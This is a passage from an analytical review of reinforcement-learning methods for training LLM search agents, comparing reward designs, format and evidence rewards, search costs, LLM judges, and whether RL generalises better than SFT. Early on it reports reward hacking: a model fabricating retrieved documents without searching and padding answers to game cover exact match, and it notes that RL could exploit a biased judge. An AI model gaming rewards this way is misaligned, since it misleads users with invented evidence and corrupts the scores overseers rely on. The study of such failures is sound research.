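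The first stage mattered most for Llama. When Song and colleagues left it out, the Llama model stopped searching and answered every question directly. If a model almost never searches, training has little chance to reinforce searching.

The model also took two shortcuts in the text it wrote. In some rollouts it produced the tags for retrieved documents without sending a query, and filled them with made-up documents. When the reward was cover exact match, it often wrote long answers that included the reference among a lot of extra information. In response, Song and colleagues tightened the format rules so that the model could not write documents without a search and could put only a short final answer between the answer tags.

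F1 discourages padding without any extra rule. Adding ten needless words to a correct three-word answer reduces its score from 1 to 0.38. But padding had a modest effect on the final models. On HotpotQA, the model trained on cover exact match scored 65.0% by that measure and 53.4% by exact match. That gap of 11.6 points compares with 7.4 for the model trained on F1. On the other two test sets, the two models had similar gaps.

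### Format rewards

In their follow-up study, Jin and colleagues added a milder format reward to Search-R1, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2 for the 3B and 14B models and 0.4 for the 7B models:

| | Correct format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong answer | λ | 0 |

The improvement depended on the starting model, although the paper describes it as consistent. The average score rose in five of six comparisons that started from a base model, but in only three of six that started from an instruct model. Instruct models can already follow a format, so they have less room to improve.

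The 3B base model trained with PPO gained the most, and nearly all of its gain came from multi-hop questions. Its score rose from 8.8% to 32.3% on Bamboogle and from 4.9% to 15.0% on MuSiQue, but only from 40.6% to 42.8% on Natural Questions, where one search is usually enough. The format reward probably helped this small model learn to make several searches in a row, which requires getting the tags right each time.

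A larger $\lambda$ made training converge faster, but too large a value lowered the final score. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, a well-formatted wrong answer earns 40% of the full reward, and as $\lambda$ grows, getting the answer right adds less reward.

### Rewards for finding evidence

An intermediate reward gives credit for useful steps even if the final answer is wrong. Jin and colleagues tried a simple version in which a well-formatted rollout with a wrong answer earned an extra 0.1 if any retrieved passage contained the reference answer. This lowered the average score in three of four comparisons, by 1.0 to 4.9 points, and raised it by 0.3 points in the fourth. Larger bonuses made the results worse. Jin and colleagues conclude that the outcome reward already encourages good queries, since the model usually needs them to answer correctly.

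The design of this bonus may also have limited its effect. On the question about Citibank's founding year, a model that finds the year 1812 but never looks up the president gets no bonus, because no passage it has read contains "James Madison". The bonus is also added to the total reward for the whole rollout, so it can only separate better failed rollouts from worse ones and does not help assign credit to individual searches.

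Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2026), in *SubSearch*, reward the queries themselves and need no labelled evidence. Their 3-billion-parameter model can split a question into up to three sub-questions and search for them together. A separate model converts each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the training program computes two rewards from these:

- **Answerability** is the average similarity between a sub-question and the top three documents it retrieves.
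- **Decomposition** is higher when the sub-questions together stay close to the original question but differ from one another.

The program adds these rewards only when the final answer is wrong, and gives them less weight as the model improves. An earlier version added them to every rollout, which penalised correct answers that came from imperfect sub-questions.

With GRPO, SubSearch scored higher than Search-R1 on all seven test sets, for example 36.2% against 29.7% on HotpotQA. In separate tests of the reward, both signals helped on HotpotQA, but intermediate rewards hurt on Natural Questions, where the questions often can't be split.

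Much of SubSearch's lead over Search-R1 may come from its format reward, which the Search-R1 baseline lacks. Petcu and colleagues found this reward vital for preventing an early collapse. SubSearch averages 36.7% over the seven sets, while Jin and colleagues reached 38.2% with a format reward alone, also using GRPO on a 3B Qwen2.5 base model. The two runs differ in other details, but this comparison gives no evidence that the similarity rewards add anything beyond a format reward. Similarity is also a weak measure of usefulness, since a sub-question can closely match a document that doesn't help answer the original question.

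The best evidence for intermediate rewards comes from harder questions on the live web. In *PrimeSeeker*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 10,000 expert trajectories, then used RL to train two variants from that checkpoint on the same questions. The reward for one variant depended only on the final answer, while the reward for the other also used a list of facts that a successful search should establish, which the researchers had saved when they constructed each question.

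An auditor model reads each rollout and marks the facts that its retrieved evidence supports. Mentioning a fact in a query or asserting it without evidence does not count. Each intermediate fact earns a bonus of 0.1, even if the final answer is wrong. Each fact that directly supports the answer earns 0.2, but only if the answer is right. The total bonus cannot exceed 0.5. The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt, in per cent. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, and xbench-DeepSearch tests multi-step searching.

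| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch 2505 | xbench-DeepSearch 2510 | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34.3 | 40.8 | 71.6 | 40.3 | 58.3 | 49.1 |
| SFT, then RL on the answer | 32.8 | 47.5 | 74.0 | 35.8 | 56.3 | 49.3 |
| SFT, then RL on the answer and evidence | 39.2 | 42.3 | 76.0 | 41.0 | 62.1 | 52.1 |

RL that rewarded only the answer lowered accuracy on three of the five benchmarks and left the average almost unchanged. RL with the evidence reward beat SFT on all five, though it did worse than the answer-only reward on BrowseComp-ZH. Peng and colleagues used 200 questions from each BrowseComp set, so small differences may be due to chance. They also ran RL for only 64 steps, and longer training could change the ranking.

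Their result is compatible with Jin and colleagues' negative one. The evidence reward covers every fact in the chain, and an auditor checks that the retrieved text supports each one, whereas Jin and colleagues looked for a single string. The evidence reward may also matter more on hard questions. When all four attempts at a question fail, it can still score an attempt that found three of the facts above one that found none, which gives GRPO a training signal. However, someone has to supply the list of facts, which ordinary question-and-answer datasets often lack.

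### Does the model learn when it needs to search?

During training, models adjust how much they search to how useful searching is. Jin and colleagues found that a model trained with a search engine that returned random text learned to avoid searching altogether. A model trained with BM25, an older engine that matches keywords, searched often but inefficiently, while better engines made training more stable. Song and colleagues saw more searches when they included harder questions in the training set. But more searching did not always bring better answers. Their Llama model searched more when trained with GRPO than with Reinforce++, another algorithm that needs no critic, but the average scores were nearly the same, at 59.0% and 58.9%.

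A model could adapt in this way just by searching more or less often on every question. Recognising which facts it can recall without searching is a different skill, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure in *Search Wisely*. They looked for two kinds of mistake: over-searching, where the model looks up something it could have answered without help, and under-searching, where it gets a step wrong without searching.

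They used another language model, QwQ-32B, to split trajectories from four multi-hop test sets into steps. For each step with a search, they cut the text off just before the query and had the agent answer from its own knowledge. If the answer was equivalent to the one it gave after searching, they counted the search as unnecessary. For each step without a search, they compared the agent's answer with one from GPT-4o and counted a mismatch as a missed search.

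| Agent | Needless searches, as a share of steps with a search | Wrong answers, as a share of steps without a search |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher (7B) | 20.2% | 63% |
| Search-R1 (7B) | 27.7% | 34.0% |

The first column is fairly convincing, although two equivalent answers can both be wrong, and a search that confirms a correct guess may still be worthwhile. The second column is a poor measure of missed searches, so the 63% does not mean that R1-Searcher skipped 63% of the searches it needed. A step can go wrong because the model misread an earlier document or made a reasoning error, and another search might not have helped. GPT-4o's answer can also be wrong.

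Wu, Zhang and colleagues also compared the number of searches with the number of linked facts in each question. On MuSiQue, Search-R1 made more searches than there were facts in 51.2% of cases, and R1-Searcher in 10.6%. The prompt may explain much of this difference, because R1-Searcher's instructions limit each query to a single fact. Search-R1 was also less accurate when it made extra searches, answering 17% of MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 31% when the number of searches matched the number of facts. Some of the extra searches were probably attempts to recover after an earlier one found nothing useful, rather than waste.

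### Adding a confidence threshold

Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed a change to the reward, β-GRPO, to reduce both kinds of mistake. They had noticed that when a model attempted the same question several times, the attempts with more confident search queries tended to be more accurate. They measured confidence by the lowest probability the model gave to any token in its queries. Under β-GRPO, a correct answer earns 1 if that probability is above 0.4 and otherwise earns 0, the same as a wrong answer.

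The method did not work for training from scratch, because the threshold kept the model from learning to search effectively. The experiments therefore started from a trained 3B Search-R1 model and continued training for 200 steps, either with plain GRPO or with the threshold.

| Continued training | Average exact match | Needless searches | Wrong answers in steps without a search |
|---|---|---|---|
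| Plain GRPO | 30.9% | 21.1% | 42.0% |
| β-GRPO | 34.4% | 19.9% | 34.7% |

The threshold improved accuracy but hardly changed the rate of needless searches. This makes sense because the probability of a query's tokens measures the model's confidence in the wording, which can be high even for a question the model could answer without searching. The reward also applies no threshold to rollouts without searches, so it penalises a missed search only when the final answer is wrong.

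### Making searches cost something

A more direct method is to reduce the reward for a correct answer if the model searched for it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 without a search and 0.9 with one. If the model is right 95% of the time either way, searching earns 0.855 on average and answering from memory earns 0.95. Without the penalty, the two would earn the same. If the model is right 60% of the time with a search and 20% without, searching still earns more, 0.54 against 0.2.

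Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MMSearch-R1*, used such a penalty to train a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. It can make up to two web searches, using the image, text or both. They also balanced the training data. An earlier version of the model attempted every candidate question eight times, and they labelled a question search-free if any attempt succeeded without searching. The final set had about 3,400 questions that required a search and 1,600 that did not.

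The trained model used 67.1% of the searches available to it and averaged 54.6% accuracy over five test sets. The untrained model, in a fixed pipeline that always made both searches, averaged 51.6%. Removing either the penalty or the data balancing pushed the search rate to nearly 100% and slightly raised the reward, so using both avoided about a third of the searches.

The model also searched less on test sets where it already knew more, including two that supplied no training questions. Its search rate was 88.5% on MMSearch, which covers recent news and rare facts, and 42.5% on SimpleVQA. Before training, it had correctly answered 12.8% of the MMSearch questions and 38.4% of the SimpleVQA questions without searching.

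The overall search rate still depended on the training mix. When Wu, Deng and colleagues instead trained on a subset with relatively few search-free questions, the search rate rose to 77.3% and accuracy to 55.7%. When they made the trained model perform both searches every time, it still beat the untrained one, so RL had also improved its queries or its use of the results. The three-point lead over the fixed pipeline is therefore not evidence that skipping searches improves answers.

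### Training only the searcher

In all these systems, one model both searches and writes the answer, so a higher score can come from better searching or from an answer that fits the scoring rule better. *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two jobs by training a 7B searcher to collect documents and pass them to a second model, the generator, whose weights stay fixed.

The searcher begins with the documents that the original question retrieves. It then writes queries, selects up to three useful documents from each set of results, and decides when to stop. Its reward is the improvement over one-shot RAG:

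$$\text{reward}=\mathrm{Acc}\big(\text{answer from the searcher's documents}\big)-\mathrm{Acc}\big(\text{answer from one-shot RAG}\big)$$

Jiang and colleagues trained only on questions that the generator got wrong with one-shot RAG, so the second term was always 0. The searcher gets no reward for questions that one-shot RAG already solves.

s3 was trained for 20 steps on about 2,400 questions, while Search-R1 was trained on about 170,000. In the tests, Claude 3 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, answered questions using documents from different searchers, and any wording that contained the right answer counted as correct. Haiku averaged 58.9% over six general test sets with s3's documents, 57.8% with documents from the 7B Search-R1, and 51.1% with one-shot RAG. On MuSiQue, however, it scored higher with Search-R1's documents (29.3%) than with s3's (26.2%). On five medical test sets, with medical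 texts added to the search collection, Haiku scored 76.6% with s3's documents and 71.8% with Search-R1's, though neither searcher had trained on medical questions.

s3's small number of training questions is a little misleading, because Jiang and colleagues first ran one-shot RAG on the full set of about 170,000 to find the ones it failed on. Search-R1 might also have done most of its learning well before its training ended. Still, s3 shows that a model can learn to search usefully without learning to write answers.

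Their results also reveal how much Search-R1 had learned about answer format. They took the documents that the 7B Search-R1 had retrieved and gave them to an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Who writes the answer from Search-R1's documents | Exact match | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 itself | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.3% | 54.0% |

Given the same documents, the untrained model scored slightly higher than Search-R1 on the lenient measure but matched the reference answer exactly less than half as often. Much of what Search-R1 learned about answering was therefore to give the short form that exact match requires. Its lead over one-shot RAG also depends on the measure. Search-R1's own paper reported a lead of 12.7 points for the 7B model by exact match. On the lenient measure, its lead over one-shot RAG with the untrained model was 4.2 points, on almost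 the same test sets.

Exact match works as a reward in some systems and fails in others, partly because only some can learn to write answers in the form it requires. Search-R1 can learn to write short answers, so good searches soon start to earn rewards. In s3 the generator cannot change its style, and if it writes a full sentence, exact match gives 0 however good the documents are. When Jiang and colleagues trained the searcher on exact match, it reached only 50.5% on the general test sets, slightly below one-shot RAG.

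### When another model does the scoring

String matching becomes less reliable as answers get longer and more free-form. It fails to match "twenty-five" with "25", or "3 kilograms" with "3 kg". Cover exact match can also accept an answer that means the opposite of the reference, since "That statement is not true" contains "true". Jiang and colleagues removed yes/no and true/false questions from their training data for this reason.

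For the rest, they combined two checks. A program first looks for the reference in the answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. If it finds no match, a language model decides whether the answer contains the reference in some other form. Three annotators labelled 1,000 answers to test this method. It accepted 96.4% of the answers the annotators considered correct, while exact match accepted 15.8%. These percentages cover only correct answers, so they don't measure how many wrong answers each method accepts.

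Using a model judge as the reward raised scores in two experiments. Jiang and colleagues' searcher averaged 59.6% when a judge scored every training answer, 58.9% with the combined method and 57.1% with string matching alone. The judge was slower and more expensive, so they chose the combined method. When Wu, Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of exact match for the accuracy reward, their model's average rose from 55.7% to 59.5%.

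The second gain is hard to interpret because GPT-4o also scored the test, using the same prompt as in training. If GPT-4o tends to accept certain wrong answers, RL will make those answers more common, and the test will count them as correct. Wu, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and may struggle with questions beyond its knowledge. This is a particular problem for search agents, whose questions often concern recent or obscure facts. The prompt includes the reference answer, which helps, but it also tells GPT-4o to accept additional details if they are factually correct, and GPT-4o has no search engine to check them.

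String matching and an LLM judge can produce very different scores for the same answers. Song and colleagues scored their test results both by cover exact match and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. On HotpotQA, R1-Searcher scored 65.4% by cover exact match and 75.0% with the judge. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the prompting method IRCoT, run with GPT-4o-mini, scored 49.2% by cover exact match and only 11.4% with the judge. Long answers that mention the reference answer without settling on it could produce this gap, as could judging errors. R1-Searcher's lead over IRCoT on this dataset is 14 points by cover exact match and 54 with the judge.

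Testing with a different judge from the one used in training reduces the risk of rewarding one model's quirks. Jiang and colleagues used a Qwen model as the judge in training and Claude 3 Haiku in testing. But both judges had the same instructions, to check whether the response contains a reference answer, so either could pass "29 January 1820 or 20 June 1837" if one of those dates was the reference answer.

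## Where did the claim that reinforcement learning generalises better come from?

The best-known source of the claim is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, January 2025), which appeared two months before the first open search agents. It compared the two methods on a card game and on street navigation, neither of which involved a search engine. Researchers working on search agents then adopted the claim and tested it on question-answering datasets, where the evidence for it is weaker.

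### Five meanings of generalisation

Researchers use the word for at least five different things.

| Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on new datasets | The score on datasets that supplied no training questions |
| Carry-over | The gain on new datasets divided by the gain on the training datasets |
| Performance with new tools | The score with a different search engine, or with tools that were absent from training |
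| Retention | The change in abilities that the training did not target, such as arithmetic |
| New solutions | The problems that the trained model can solve but the starting model fails on in many attempts, measured by pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) with a large k |

A method can do well on accuracy on new datasets but badly on the share of its training gain that carries over to them. Suppose a model scores 20% before training, both on its training datasets and on new ones. Method A raises these scores to 60% and 40%, and method B raises both to 30%. Method A is more accurate on new datasets, but only half of its gain carries over, while all of method B's does. Neither measure shows whether the model can use a different search engine or has become worse at arithmetic.

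### The card game and the street routes

In the card game, the model has to write an equation that makes 24 from the values of four cards, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand includes at least one of them. The prompt always states the rule.

A hand might contain an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king. If the king is worth 10, then 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 gives 24. If it is worth 13, that solution no longer works, but (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 does. A model that has learned to read every king as 10 will fail when kings are worth 13, however good its arithmetic is.

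In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through a city and chooses an action at each point. During training it uses compass directions for turns, such as "north" or "southwest", but in the test it must use relative directions, such as "left" or "slightly right". Both tasks have a text version and an image version. In the image version, the model must also recognise the cards or landmarks.

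Chu and colleagues first trained Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT on each task. They then continued training from that checkpoint with either more SFT or PPO, using the same amount of computation for both. Each SFT example showed one expert answer to one prompt. Under RL, the model could make several attempts at the same problem, up to five in the card game and two in navigation. A program checked each attempt and gave the model the result.

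The table shows the scores under the changed rules. The card-game scores are the percentage of hands solved within the allowed attempts, and the navigation scores are the percentage of individual actions that were correct.

| Task | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
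| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL raised all four scores, while SFT lowered each of them by more than RL raised it. The largest gap, 90.5 points in text navigation, combines an 11-point gain under RL with a 79.5-point loss under SFT. The checkpoint could already use relative directions quite well, and further SFT on compass directions destroyed that ability. The result is therefore as much about whether training preserves existing abilities as about whether it teaches skills that transfer.

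RL improved scores more when the rules stayed the same and only the images changed. After training on black cards, RL raised the score on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, RL raised the success rate on a benchmark of routes around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That benchmark has only 18 routes, so the scores correspond to 3 completed routes before training, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT. SFT's decline is only one route, but RL's gain is too large to be luck.

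### What the experiment leaves open

Much of RL's advantage in the card game seems to come from practice at correcting mistakes. Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts the model could make at each hand while holding total computation constant. RL raised the score under the changed rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points with one.

The standard SFT examples contained no mistakes to correct, which could have put SFT at a disadvantage. So Chu and colleagues also tried examples whose prompts included wrong attempts and the program's feedback on them. Performance under the changed rule still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from "the fundamental nature of SFT training rather than the SFT data". This is a broad conclusion from one variation on one text game. The new examples still used only one rule, so the model didn't need the prompt to tell which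 rule applied.

The equal compute budgets also give SFT more opportunity to overfit, because RL spends much of its computation on generating attempts. By the paper's formula, each training token in the card game takes three times as much computation under RL as under SFT, so SFT trains on about three times as many tokens. If all of these tokens reflect the same rule, a shorter SFT run might have done less damage.

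RL also depended on the SFT that came before it. Without an initial round of SFT, every RL run on the text card game failed, because the untuned model wrote long, rambling responses that the program could not extract an answer from. Too much SFT was also a problem. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a navigation checkpoint whose accuracy under the changed rule had already fallen below 1%, RL could not restore it. Their positive results therefore apply to RL after a moderate amount of SFT.

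Two of the four comparisons in the table are weaker than they look. In the image version of the card game, SFT did not learn even the training rule as well as RL did, and ten further runs with different settings did not fix this, so the comparison is a poor test of whether learning transfers. In the image version of navigation, the 45.0% is accuracy per action, and one wrong action makes the route fail. Neither method completed more than 1% of routes.

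"Memorizes" is also a stronger word than the results support. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but their main tests measure accuracy under new conditions. A model that solves unfamiliar hands correctly but treats every king as 10 has learned a rule that is too narrow, rather than copied training examples.

### How the claim reached search

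In the introduction to R1-Searcher (March 2025), Song and colleagues cited the card-game paper as evidence that distillation by SFT can make a model memorise solution paths and do worse in new situations. They offered RL with a search engine as an alternative. Jin and colleagues made a more practical objection to SFT, that good search trajectories are hard to obtain in large numbers.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, still takes RL's advantage as its starting point and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. It also notes that SFT on a stronger model's outputs can beat RL at reasoning when the models are fairly small, as most of the search agents discussed so far are.

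The card game is an imperfect guide to search, however, because its test contradicts a rule the model learned in training. A king that was always worth 10 is now worth 13. Search agents usually face new questions but use the same search engine and tags, and give the same kind of short answer, as in training. A habit from training, such as looking up one fact at a time, will normally still work. SFT should therefore have less trouble with a new question-answering dataset than with a changed rule.

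### Search-R1's main comparison

Jin and colleagues trained models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested them on those two datasets and five others. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter models' average exact-match scores, in per cent, separately for the two training datasets and the other five. The last column shows carry-over, measured from the untrained instruct model's direct answers.

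| Training | Search | Two training datasets | Five new datasets | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answer | No | 15.9 | 19.0 | – |
| None, one-shot RAG | One retrieval | 32.4 | 29.6 | – |
| SFT | Probably not | 26.8 | 18.2 | None |
| RL without search, base model | No | 27.0 | 27.9 | 80% |
| RL without search, instruct model | No | 25.4 | 27.9 | 93% |
| Rejection sampling | Yes | 34.6 | 34.9 | 85% |
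| Search-R1, instruct model | Yes | 38.2 | 38.7 | 88% |
| Search-R1, base model | Yes | 45.7 | 42.1 | 78% |

The best Search-R1 model beats SFT by 18.9 points on the training datasets and by 23.9 on the new ones. But the SFT model probably could not search, so RL's larger lead on the new datasets is not strong evidence that it generalises better.

The paper describes the RL baseline as trained without a search engine and rejection sampling as using one, but it doesn't specify, even in its appendix on experimental settings, whether the SFT model could search or reason before answering. The scores suggest that it did neither. On PopQA, the SFT model scored 12.1%. The untrained model scored 14.0% from memory and 39.2% with one-shot RAG, so an SFT model with search should have scored much higher. On Bamboogle, whose questions require two facts, asking the untrained model to reason step by step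 raised its score from 12.0% to 23.2%. The SFT model scored 11.2%, about what one would expect if it answered immediately.

Search therefore accounts for most of the 23.9-point lead on new datasets. The base model scored 27.9% on them when trained by RL without search and 42.1% when trained by RL with search. That 14.2-point difference doesn't come from the choice between RL and SFT, because both models were trained by RL.

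The remaining 9.7 points separate SFT from RL without search, and this part does resemble the card-game result. The two models did equally well on the training datasets, at 26.8% and 27.0%, but RL did much better on the new ones. The pattern also holds for the other model sizes, here with RL on the instruct models:

| Model size | SFT, training datasets | SFT, new datasets | RL without search, training datasets | RL without search, new datasets |
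|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +9.0 | +2.3 | +8.2 | +9.3 |
| 7B | +10.9 | −0.7 | +9.5 | +8.9 |
| 14B | +9.7 | −0.6 | +10.7 | +11.5 |

These are changes in percentage points from the untrained instruct model's direct answers. RL's gains carried over almost completely, while SFT's hardly did. But the RL models reason before they answer, and the SFT models probably learned to answer straight away, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of RL from that of reasoning. The need to combine several facts can't fully explain RL's lead, though, because the 7B instruct model trained by RL led SFT by about 18 points both on Bamboogle and on TriviaQA, where one fact is often enough.

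### The fairer rival

Rejection sampling is a better comparison because it is also a form of SFT, but its examples, the model's own correct attempts, contain searches.

With this change, SFT's weakness on new datasets disappears. Rejection sampling scored 34.6% on the training datasets and 34.9% on the new ones. It beat one-shot RAG by 2.2 points on the training datasets and by 5.3 on the new ones, whereas one would expect a model that had memorised its examples to gain more on the training datasets.

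RL still had higher accuracy. On the new datasets, Search-R1 led rejection sampling by 7.2 points when it started from the base model and by 3.8 when it started from the instruct model. On the training datasets, the leads were 11.1 and 3.6 points. RL did not consistently have higher carry-over, which was 88% for Search-R1 from the instruct model, 85% for rejection sampling and 78% for Search-R1 from the base model, even though the last had the highest accuracy on the new datasets. A search engine helps on every dataset, which raises carry-over for all three models, so these percentages are only a rough guide to what the models learned from training.

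The reported improvement also depends on the baseline. The Search-R1 paper's introduction reports a relative improvement of 41% for the 7B model, which is roughly its lead over one-shot RAG (43.1% against 30.4%). The abstract reports 24%, which fits a comparison with rejection sampling, whose average over all seven datasets is 34.8%.

Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of RL, because Search-R1 was trained on a very large number of attempts. Its PPO run lasted 500 steps with a batch size of 512, or about 256,000 attempts, and the model improved during the run. A single round of rejection sampling uses attempts from a model that has not yet improved. Experiments would need to give both methods the same questions and the same number of attempts to separate the effect of the learning method from that of the amount of training.

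### R1-Searcher's direct test

Song and colleagues directly compared a model trained with RL and one trained with SFT, both of which could search. The SFT model was trained for three passes over the 4,768 trajectories from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct described earlier. Both methods used training questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and neither model was trained on Bamboogle. The scores are exact-match percentages.

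| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SFT | 37.0 | 42.5 | 40.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, RL | 58.0 | 55.4 | 45.6 |
| RL's lead | 21.0 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 36.0 | 38.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 58.4 | 55.0 | 44.0 |
| RL's lead | 22.4 | 17.0 | 4.6 |

RL scored higher than SFT on every dataset, and Song and colleagues conclude that it generalises better. The scores support this if generalising better means being more accurate on a new dataset. But RL's lead was much smaller on the new dataset, Bamboogle, than on the two training datasets. If SFT had memorised its training data and RL had learned a general skill, the lead should have been larger on Bamboogle. The Qwen model trained by SFT even scored higher on Bamboogle than on HotpotQA, one of its training datasets.

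RL's lead on HotpotQA comes partly from the form of the answers. RL rewarded the model for matching the reference closely, while SFT trained it to copy another model's style. When answers are scored by cover exact match, RL's lead for Qwen falls from 21.0 to 15.9 points on HotpotQA and from 12.9 to 9.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but rises from 4.8 to 6.4 on Bamboogle. The lead is still smallest on Bamboogle, the new dataset, but by a narrower margin.

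On Bamboogle's 125 questions, RL's 4.8-point lead over SFT with Qwen is a difference of six answers, 57 against 51. If their answers were independent, two equally good models would differ by six or more answers over 40% of the time. The lead with Llama is just as small, and Llama's SFT score of 39.4% does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 125, so it may be an average of several runs or a misprint. RL was ahead for both models on all three answer scores, so a small real advantage is plausible. Song and colleagues also tested their RL models on MuSiQue, another dataset that was new to the models, but left it out of the comparison with SFT, so the evidence on new data rests on these 125 questions.

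RL also had more training than SFT, with about 130,000 attempts, roughly 27 times the number of SFT trajectories. For RL, Song and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, which Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct needed at least ten attempts to answer correctly. The same model produced the SFT trajectories. Song and colleagues do not say how hard the SFT questions were, but a model produces good trajectories most readily on easy questions, so the SFT set may have contained more of those. Difficulty made some difference under RL, where replacing the hardest questions with medium ones lowered the average score from 60.8% to 58.8%.

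### Copying a teacher's habits

Song and colleagues looked at the models' outputs to explain the gap, and found that the SFT model relied more on its memory and searched at worse moments. Their example is the question about the last king from Britain's House of Hanover. The model trained with RL searches for the king's name, finds William IV, searches for the date of his death and answers correctly.

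The model trained with SFT wrongly recalls that George III was the last Hanoverian king. It then searches for the date of his death, finds 29 January 1820 and takes this as confirmation. The search works, but the model uses it to look up a detail about the wrong person and never checks its assumption.

This could be a weakness of SFT in general, or the model could have picked up the habit from its teacher. About one in ten of the example trajectories contained no search at all, and SFT trains a model to reproduce the examples' balance between searching and relying on memory. Trajectories from a more careful teacher might have taught it to check who the last king was. One example can't settle which explanation is right, but it does show why a result from one set of demonstrations may not apply to SFT in general.

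### RL can overfit too

In another experiment in the same paper, Song and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B by RL on each of the two datasets separately and on the mixture.

| RL training questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA only | 46.0 | 45.0 | 31.2 |
| HotpotQA only | 53.8 | 46.7 | 44.0 |
| Both | 58.0 | 55.4 | 45.6 |

The model trained only on 2WikiMultiHopQA earned higher rewards during training than the one trained only on HotpotQA, but did worse on all three tests. Song and colleagues suggest that the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA are less varied and that RL overfitted to them. On Bamboogle this model scored 31.2%, compared with 40.8% for the model trained by SFT on both datasets.

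The choice of training questions thus changed RL's score on Bamboogle by up to 14.4 points, three times the gap between RL and SFT. This result also calls for caution because Bamboogle has only 125 questions, but it does not fit the idea that RL generalises well whatever it trains on.

### How far does "out-of-domain" reach?

Later papers adopted Search-R1's division of the datasets. *REX-RAG* (2025), for example, also trains on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and calls the other five sets out-of-domain. The questions in those five sets do differ from the training questions.

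Almost everything else stays the same. In Search-R1's tests, the model uses the same retriever on the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia and gives a short answer scored by exact match. According to *Thinking as Compression* (2026), Natural Questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA all draw on Wikipedia articles, so a model trained on the first two is tested on much the same kind of text in the third.

Search-R1 learned to give short answers, which helps on all seven datasets because they share an answer format. Some of the gain that appears to generalise may therefore come from learning that format.

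New datasets are not necessarily harder, either. The 7B base version of Search-R1 had its highest score, 63.8%, on TriviaQA, which supplied no training questions. One-shot RAG with an untrained model also did best there, at 58.5%. A high average on the five new datasets reflects the choice of datasets as much as how well the model generalises.

Some multi-hop questions also have shortcuts. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, give an example from HotpotQA that asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A model is meant to identify Kurt Vonnegut and then find the novel. But the supplied passages mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the answer without working out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

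To measure how common such shortcuts were, Trivedi and colleagues trained models that could not answer the questions in the intended way. One had to answer from a single paragraph, although every question was meant to need at least two. Another was given only the question. The table shows the F1 scores of the models' answers.

| What the model could see | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
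| The question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |

These models chose from a small set of supplied paragraphs, while a search agent has to find its own, so the first row does not apply directly to search. The second row helps explain why the untrained 7B model in Search-R1's tests, without retrieval, reached 25.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 3.1% on MuSiQue. A good score on 2WikiMultiHopQA is weaker evidence than a good score on MuSiQue that a model has learned to chain searches.

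MuSiQue is better protected against shortcuts, but it overlaps with Search-R1's training data in another way. Trivedi and colleagues built it by joining single-fact questions from five existing Wikipedia-based datasets, including Natural Questions. For instance, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?". If a component question came from the part of Natural Questions that Search-R1 trained on, RL had already rewarded the model for correctly answering part of the test question.

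The extent of the overlap is unknown. Trivedi and colleagues ensured that MuSiQue's training and test questions shared no component questions, component answers or supporting paragraphs. That does not prevent overlap when a model is trained on Natural Questions itself, and they do not state which part of that dataset they used. This kind of leakage can raise scores substantially. When they split the questions at random instead, one model's F1 rose from 42.3 to 87.3, and the model limited to a single paragraph reached 85.1.

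The effect on Search-R1 is probably much smaller, since only some of MuSiQue's component questions come from Natural Questions and the model still has to link them. Its 7B base version scored 19.6% on MuSiQue, the lowest of its seven results. The SFT and rejection-sampling models were also trained on Natural Questions, so this gives RL no obvious advantage. But the overlap means MuSiQue is not fully out-of-domain for any of these models.

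## Does the advantage hold when both methods train on the same questions?

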